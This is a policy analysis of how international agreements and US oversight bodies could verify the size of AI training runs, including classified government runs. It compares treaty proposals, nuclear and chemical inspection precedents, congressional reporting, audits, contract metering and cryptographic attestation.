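Since 2024, researchers have published detailed proposals for checking whether countries comply with limits on AI training. Governments would generally have to declare where their AI chips are, accept monitoring of those sites, and let other parties search for undeclared sites. The proposals differ in how small a cluster they would cover and how they would check what it is used for.

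*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the strictest proposals, a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI far more capable than humans a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It would cap further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³ FLOP each. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access.

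These limits would restrict classified training runs, including fine-tuning. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be 100 times the prohibition threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model on intelligence reports with 6 × 10²² FLOP would be allowed only with an international authority's approval and monitoring. Almost none of the American overseers would routinely hear of such a job today.

Baker and colleagues set a higher bar. They consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, so most fine-tuning would escape. A government would declare its large uses of AI computing, and inspectors would check that each declaration was true, that the known data centers had no other large uses, and that no large data centers were hidden. The paper describes six independent ways to do this:

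- security features inside the chips that record what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure the chips' electricity use or other physical signals;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by each government.

Baker and colleagues think each could provide meaningful evidence, but many of the technical ones do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The last three could start sooner, but secrecy laws would obstruct them most directly, since a cleared employee could not answer an inspector's questions without the government's permission.

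*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count the servers in a hall, but learning what those servers have been running is harder. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a prohibited run.

Sensors could help while a run is under way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor that checked an H200 chip's current against its declared work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, inspectors would have to attach a sensor inside the hall and make the first recordings on the host's own chips. If those recordings included training, the monitor could later miss hidden training.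 The experiment used one chip and a small model, so it shows little about how the method would work across 32,000 chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world, without attaching devices to individual chips or servers. The records would give inspectors evidence of what the clusters had done, which they would check by other means. In a classified region, that link connects to the government's secret networks, so an agency may be less willing to accept a foreign device there than anywhere else.

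### Classified sites in the proposals

Most of these proposals treat secrecy as a matter of protecting company secrets and model weights, and they do not work out what should happen if a government refuses to open a site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals but leave out legal and sovereignty problems. They conclude that chips inside a monitored facility are easier to deal with than hidden ones, and that as the size limit falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly assumes that large clusters would very likely be known and monitored, while violators might use small secret data centers.

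A classified region fits neither description, because it can be large, publicly known and closed to inspectors. Better satellites would not solve this.

The chip-monitoring article in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues accounts for national security by allowing less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. That is sensible if the automated checks work. However, Scher and Thiergart argued earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that more physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Classified sites would therefore depend on technology whose gaps couldn't be filled by more physical access. Scher and Thiergart also expect inspections to be harder if AI data centers are on military installations.

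Baker and colleagues list limits on military models, such as a ban on training with weapons data, among the rules a treaty might contain. To verify such a ban, inspectors would need some assurance about the contents of secret training data, which is much more sensitive than a count of operations. The paper notes that small models may be enough for many narrow military uses, so a rule aimed at large training runs could miss them.

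A refusal to cooperate is also less informative at a classified site, because an intelligence agency would refuse to admit foreign inspectors whether or not it was training a large model. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty can presume that a party that blocks verification is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Under that presumption, every government with classified computing would look guilty, so governments would probably not sign such a treaty without an exception.

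### Nuclear material outside safeguards

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as models for controlling AI computing. Both had to deal with governments' military secrets, and the nuclear regime has an explicit way to take material out of inspection.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded.

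Paragraph 14 lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military activity that the treaty allows. The country must declare that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives, and that the activity does not break any promise to use the material only peacefully. It must also agree with the IAEA on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the withdrawal. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but its consent does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified information about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil and Australia have both discussed arrangements with the IAEA for nuclear-powered submarines.

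A similar rule for computing would let a government tell an inspectorate that it was withdrawing 32,000 H100s for 90 days, without explaining why. The rule would preserve the total chip count, and other countries could calculate the largest run the withdrawn chips could support in that time, about 10²⁶ FLOP.

The analogy weakens once the chips come back. Inspectors can measure returned nuclear material, and its composition shows a good deal about what happened to it in a reactor. A returned chip looks the same whether it trained a model or sat idle, and the trained model may already be stored elsewhere. The exemption would also allow the act the treaty was meant to prevent. A submarine reactor is different from a bomb, but an intelligence agency's 10²⁶ FLOP training run uses as much compute as anyone else's. Paragraph 14 would suit a treaty that banned certain uses of AI better than one that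 limited the size of training runs.

The United States has a broader exception in its voluntary inspection agreement with the IAEA, which excludes facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance. American negotiators could cite this as a precedent for excluding classified cloud regions from an AI treaty altogether.

### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead gives inspectors restricted access to secret sites. A member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The host must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, but it negotiates how much they see. Under this arrangement, called managed access, inspectors check agreed facts while the host conceals unrelated secrets.

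Under Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in some other way.

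Many treaty inspection methods could work in a data center. Inspectors could pick several halls at random and count covered server racks, and an agency could conceal its screens and documents. A sensor could report whether AI training is taking place without revealing its other data, much like a test that checks only for a banned substance.

The host's right to log off its computers would remove the main evidence of AI training. Chemical weapons inspectors can manage without the computers because nerve agents leave traces in soil and on equipment. In 1992, investigators collected soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq, and British chemists found traces of mustard gas and sarin from an attack four years earlier. A finished training run leaves records and model weights, which the host can move or withhold, but no comparable traces in the building. Inspectors would need to measure the work while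 it was happening or have logs that the host could not alter.

Experience with managed access at secret sites is also limited. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, so the procedure has been used only in practice exercises. The 1998 US law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

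### Counting covered warheads

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011 until February 2026, relied on counting. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the host declared how many warheads it carried. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check with radiation detectors.

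Inspectors could count chips while the host kept the labels and cables on its server racks covered. By letting inspectors choose which racks to examine, the host could show that a hall held no more chips than it had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that the secrecy concerns are probably manageable, because Washington and Moscow allowed each other's inspectors close to sensitive missiles and warheads. Countries also accepted cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs.

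New START limited warheads, so inspectors could check compliance by counting them. Counting 32,000 chips shows only that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is possible in 90 days. The hall would contain the same equipment if the chips spent those days answering analysts' questions. A visit of a day or so would show at most what the chips were doing at the time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance that is equivalent to the neutron measurements used under an earlier missile treaty. That treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors could tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. That claim seems right for a model's abilities, but training does have a physical signature in a chip's electricity use. The signature lasts only as long as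 the training run, and reading it reliably currently requires a sensor next to the chip.

New START also depended on each government opening its bases so that it could inspect the other's, and the arrangement deteriorated when relations did. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States and China could make a similar arrangement if both were training large models at secret sites and each worried more about the other's runs than about exposing its own.

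## Could oversight reach classified regions without disclosing secrets?

Overseers could probably learn the size of a training run without exposing secrets, though learning what the model can do would be harder. An agency could give a cleared overseer the number of computing operations without revealing the model's purpose, and agencies already give outsiders far more sensitive facts, such as details of covert operations. But no American rule requires anyone to report this number, and under most possible arrangements the agency would control what the overseer receives. People also disagree about whether there is a problem to fix.

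### Is the exemption a flaw?

The Commerce Department's view is implicit in its 2024 proposal. Section 7.300, which AGORA reproduces, lists three purposes: keeping records that help law enforcement, preventing foreign persons from using American cloud services for hacking, and safeguarding national security. An identity check on the CIA would do little for any of them, and the agency already answers to the president, an inspector general and congressional committees. Reporting to Commerce would disclose a secret to a trade regulator that has no role in supervising intelligence work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that compute-based oversight can achieve some domestic aims but is unsuitable for governing frontier AI broadly.

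The opposing view is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, so a model that helps design a pathogen is as dangerous if stolen from an agency as if stolen from a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets the goal that governments know about frontier training runs on their territory and have assessed the risks, and it suggests that regulation would discourage secret runs. But the duties it proposes, such as notifying the government before a run and sharing safety test results, fall on companies, so a government that adopted the scheme as written could still have no record of its own runs.

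Law professor Ashley Deeks worries about the executive branch overseeing itself. Her book *The Double Black Box* argues that secrecy and the opacity of AI together weaken the usual checks on national security agencies. In a Just Security piece with the same title, she writes that the country will have to rely on Congress, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers, and that no single remedy will be enough. Patel's (2025) review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, quotes her observation that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that companies are poorly placed to police agencies, partly because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. These writers mostly discuss how agencies use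 AI, so applying their arguments to training runs is an inference.

The administration's latest initiative gives Deeks's concern some support. In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will consider whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and one of its three vice chairs is a Pentagon under secretary. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that Americans want the government to be that cop, but the duties he described fall on developers. Clayton is therefore helping to decide what companies must report, and there is no sign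 that the intelligence agencies he oversees will have to report anything.

Identity checks would tell Commerce nothing about an American agency, so its argument on them is stronger than its critics'. The critics have the better argument on training reports, because the agency's existing overseers may see what a training run cost without learning its size or test results. Some of those overseers are also easy to remove. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* notes that the Trump administration fired agency inspectors general in 2025, including the Defense Department's.

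### Five ways to report a secret run

The designs below could work separately or together. In the last one, attestation, a device produces evidence about its own work that someone else can check.

| Design | Who reports, and to whom | Fields | Who could suppress it | What stops it today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified report | Provider or agency, to a cleared office | Operations, dates, chips, security of the weights | The agency, or a president who closes the channel | No rule requires it, and the 2024 proposal has no classified channel |
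| Notice to Congress | Agency head, to the intelligence or armed services committees | Operations, purpose, cost, test results | The agency, by arguing that the run does not qualify | The law contains no compute threshold |
| Standing audit | Inspector general or Government Accountability Office (GAO), to Congress | Whatever the auditors request | An agency head who stops an inquiry, or a president who fires an inspector general | No standing mandate, and GAO has weak access to intelligence work |
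| Contract clause | Provider, to the contracting officer and a second office | Chip-hours and the largest single job | The agency that writes or waives the clause | No known standard clause requires it |
| Attestation | Chips or meters, to a verifier | A total, or whether it passed a threshold | Whoever controls the meters | Immature technology and security objections |

### A classified report

The difficulty with the first design is choosing the recipient. The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would use the National Security Agency (NSA). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would give the NSA access to the models and to information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model,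 with a possible 30-day extension. The NSA has the clearances, but it is also a likely customer for classified training, and if it were one, it would be reviewing itself. An office that doesn't train or buy models would be a better choice.

The secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance is an example of oversight by people cleared to see classified information. Its federal judges have handled sensitive programs since the 1970s, and Congress now requires the government to review important opinions for declassification. Patel argues that the published opinions, though partly redacted, have helped the public understand how surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. She takes this as evidence that the government could release more about national security AI than people assume.

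The court had more trouble getting accurate facts. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been comparing incoming phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard. For about six months afterward, the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each search. In 2011 a judge complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The judges had relied on the agency's descriptions and learned of the errors when the government reported them.

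Separate training reports from the provider and the agency could reduce this dependence. The provider would base its report on billing records and the agency on training logs, and the office would investigate if the two differed by more than, say, a factor of two. This would not work for an agency that runs its own machines, since both reports would come from the same people.

A collection of such reports would tempt hackers. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had stolen 21.5 million people's background-check records from its personnel office. A list of all secret training runs would be much smaller but could reveal which agencies were investing most in AI. The office receiving the reports could limit the damage from a breach by storing customers' names separately and never collecting details of the models' purposes.

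### What one report might contain

In this invented example, an intelligence agency rents 32,000 H100-class chips and trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP between March 1 and May 30, 2027. The first column lists the fields that section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal requires for foreign customers, plus one field that the section lacks. The second column shows an entry for the cleared office, and the third shows a version that could circulate more widely.

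| Field | Cleared office | Wider version |
|---|---|---|
| Name and owners | Program number; the office keeps the agency's name separately | Withheld |
| Address and place of request | Withheld | Withheld |
| Payment details | Contract number | Withheld |
| Email and telephone | One cleared contact | Withheld |
| IP addresses and login times | Withheld | Withheld |
| Estimated operations | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
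| Start and completion dates | March 1 and May 30, 2027 | 2027 |
| Main chip and training practices | H100-class; training from scratch | Withheld |
| Protection of model weights | Accreditation level; number of people who can copy the weights | Accredited for Top Secret |
| Security incidents in the past four years | None | Combined with other programs |
| Certification | Signed by a cleared official of the provider | Confirmed |
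| Tests for dangerous abilities (not in the proposal) | Completed; the agency holds the results | Completed |

The cleared version omits most of the identity fields and keeps most of the training fields. The login records are the clearest case for withholding, because they would show where and when the engineers work, and the office doesn't need them to judge the size of a training run.

The wider version gives away much less about the facility. With exact dates, a reader can work out that the run needed about 32,000 chips. If the reader knows only that it took place in 2027, it could have lasted all year, so the calculation gives a minimum:

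10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 8,000 chips

That is about 11 megawatts of H100-class equipment, compared with the actual 45. Even this version would reveal that the agency had trained a very large model, which might itself be secret. The office could instead publish a single range for the whole government, such as "0 to 4 runs". American companies already report the number of secret national security demands they receive in bands such as 0 to 499.

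A handful of cleared staff could read the reports, because there would probably be few runs to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that only a few companies will be capable of frontier runs, each doing one or two a year, and agencies would probably do fewer. Judging the models would take many more people, and Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews.

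### A threshold for telling Congress

Congress could define a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP as a "significant anticipated intelligence activity", which would make clear that agencies must tell the intelligence committees about it. A similar provision could cover the Pentagon. Forethought points out that the defense and intelligence bills are suitable for this because Congress has to pass them every year.

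Deeks proposes a broader system of reports to Congress, modeled on those for covert action and risky cyber operations. Patel doubts that this model transfers easily, because such reports are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports commanders may run in the background all day. Her objection has less force for training, since a large run has a start date, an end date and a total amount of compute. It applies more to the continual small updates an agency might make to a finished model, because a rule based on a threshold would have to either combine them or leave them out.

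The closest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. It would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committees 15 days' notice before first deploying a "high-consequence" type of AI, such as a system that supports lethal targeting. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. The notice would describe the mission, testing and safeguards, and name the people accountable. It would not have to state the amount of computing, and no notice would be required for a trained model that was not yet in operational use.

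Another provision of the bill, which could cover training, would require contractors to report "materially concerning" model behavior that they had not already disclosed to the Pentagon, including greatly increased ability in cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. According to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), they would have seven days to report it, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. Because the requirement depends on what the model can do, a fine-tuning job of 6 × 10²² FLOP could trigger it.

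This provision also has gaps. It covers contractors that develop or provide a frontier model, so a company that only rents out machines seems to be exempt. If Pentagon staff tuned a model, its developer might not know what happened. The secretary of defense would decide which models count as frontier models. The CIA would not be covered because it is outside the Pentagon.

Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other senator had joined Gillibrand's bill in June and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill. On September 29, she and Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill, S. 5601. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes it as combining new reporting duties for large AI contractors with voluntary guidance.

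S. 5601 would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that these companies would report their security measures against theft, sabotage and insider threats, recertify them at least every 90 days, and notify the Pentagon of acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill does not require companies to report training totals, but Congress could add them to the 90-day reports fairly easily.

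A notice would inform the committees without giving them a right of approval, and 15 days is short compared with the months it takes to arrange 32,000 linked chips. Agencies might still object that notices would slow urgent work, but the delay should be small. It also matters little if a rival government refuses to do the same, because China learns nothing from a notice that stays within a cleared committee. That refusal would matter more if Congress used the notices to limit runs.

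Leaks are a more realistic worry. Deeks wants a joint congressional committee on AI, which has a precedent from the early nuclear era. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress moved control of nuclear weapons development from the military to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with a legal right to full information. In November 1949 one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, let slip on television that the United States was working on a much more powerful bomb. President Truman announced the hydrogen bomb program less than three months later. The committee was well informed and powerful, but critics thought it had become an advocate for the program it supervised, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

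Notices to Congress can also come late or be wrong. The CIA began its harsh interrogation program in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate intelligence committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush made the program public. Committee staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. During the review, CIA employees improperly searched computer files the staff were using. The investigation succeeded because the staff could read the original records, so a threshold law for training runs should probably give committees a right to the provider's usage records as well as the agency's notice. Deeks herself described congressional and court oversight as imperfect and reactive in a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University.

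Prospects for a new committee are uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and seem eager to investigate AI companies. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the Senate Democratic leadership election on December 1. The bills described here will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new members take office.

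### Auditors with a standing mandate

An inspector general can already demand most records but has to know that a run exists to ask for them. A standing mandate would solve this by requiring a yearly review of every run above a threshold, starting from the provider's list of large jobs. Forethought recommends giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use that count as federal records. If training logs had that status, destroying them without authorization could be illegal.

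GAO is harder for a president to control than an inspector general because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO could therefore oversee the Pentagon's runs, while inspectors general covered the intelligence agencies, where GAO's access is weakest. Both would need more specialists. Patel writes that agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and she wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels.

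She and Deeks also favor an expert board modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members have access to classified programs. In 2014 the privacy board reported finding no terrorism investigation in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the collection the next year. The board had begun its review only after Edward Snowden leaked the program's existence. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

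The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may be a closer model for training runs. Congress created it in 1988 to review safety at the sites that make American nuclear weapons. The board doesn't oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it has a right to any weapons information it needs. It publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. A board for AI could similarly check how an agency secured and tested a model without reviewing the intelligence mission.

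The nuclear board cannot order a plant to close, and its access has depended on support from Congress. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited the board's access to information and staff. Congress strengthened the board's legal rights in the following year's defense bill, and the department then revised the order.

### Metering in the contract

Changing cloud contracts may be the quickest route, because a president or defense secretary could order a new clause without waiting for Congress. The clause would require the provider to send the agency's contracting officer a quarterly statement of chip-hours, and to copy an inspector general automatically. Otherwise the agency would decide whether anyone else saw the statement.

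Total chip-hours alone would be little help in identifying training. The 90-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours, while a region running 10,000 chips for a whole year to answer analysts' questions would use about 88 million. The statement would need at least one more figure, such as the largest number of linked chips assigned to one job and how long the job lasted. Staff could also run an automatic check on chip readings, which Rahman and Tajdari offer as a minimally invasive option for regulators, and include only the result in the statement.

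The clause would have to cover contractors that rent capacity in a classified region for government work, because the agency may not have a contract with the cloud provider. It would also have to address Google's air-gapped product, which leaves usage records with the agency. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records about their own computing, and a similar rule could apply to an agency that acts as its own cloud provider.

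The clause is weak because an agency could waive it for a sensitive program. Requiring agencies to record each waiver and tell the inspector general would at least make waivers traceable. Providers have little reason to resist, because the work is mostly copying figures they already need for billing, but they would want legal protection for passing classified totals to a second office.

### Proving a total without showing the work

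Attestation could reduce the need to trust anyone's report. Each chip, or a meter beside it, would count operations and sign the count with a secret key that only that device holds. A cryptographic method known as a commitment could then hide the separate counts but confirm their sum. For each data hall, the provider publishes a sealed value:

sealed value = gˣ × hʳ

Here x is the hall's count, r is a random number that the provider keeps secret, and g and h are public numbers. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to change x later and still match the sealed value. Without r, the sealed value reveals nothing about x. Multiplying the sealed values of two halls adds their exponents:

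g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

If three halls performed 5, 3 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider could reveal only the total, 10²⁶, and the sum of the random numbers. An inspector could check these against the product of the sealed values without learning how the work was divided. A related technique could prove that the total was below a threshold without revealing the total.

The proof would show that the meter readings were added correctly, but not that they were accurate. It would still be valid if a meter undercounted or if some chips had no meter, even though the total would be too low. Auditors would still have to check that every chip in the region had a working meter.

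Security officials would have good reason to be cautious about putting such devices in a Top Secret region. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that on-chip governance would be a government-mandated security vulnerability at the very least, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says secrecy concerns are particularly relevant to government and military computing. It cites the NSA's Clipper chip of the 1990s, which encrypted phone calls but let authorized agencies listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the listening feature by forging a data field with a 16-bit checksum. Because such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a computer could find a forgery that worked in less than an hour. The government later abandoned the chip.

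A meter that only counts usage is safer than a chip that accepts commands, because it needs no way to read the customer's data or stop a job. Its output could leave through a data diode, a device already used on classified networks that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A person could also inspect a short message containing a total and a signature before it left, which is impossible with a continuous stream of chip readings.

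Some recent Nvidia chips can sign a statement that they are genuine and running approved software, but they do not sign a tamper-proof total of the operations in a training run. Until they do, an agency that wanted to offer a trustworthy total would have to let cleared auditors check the provider's meters in person.
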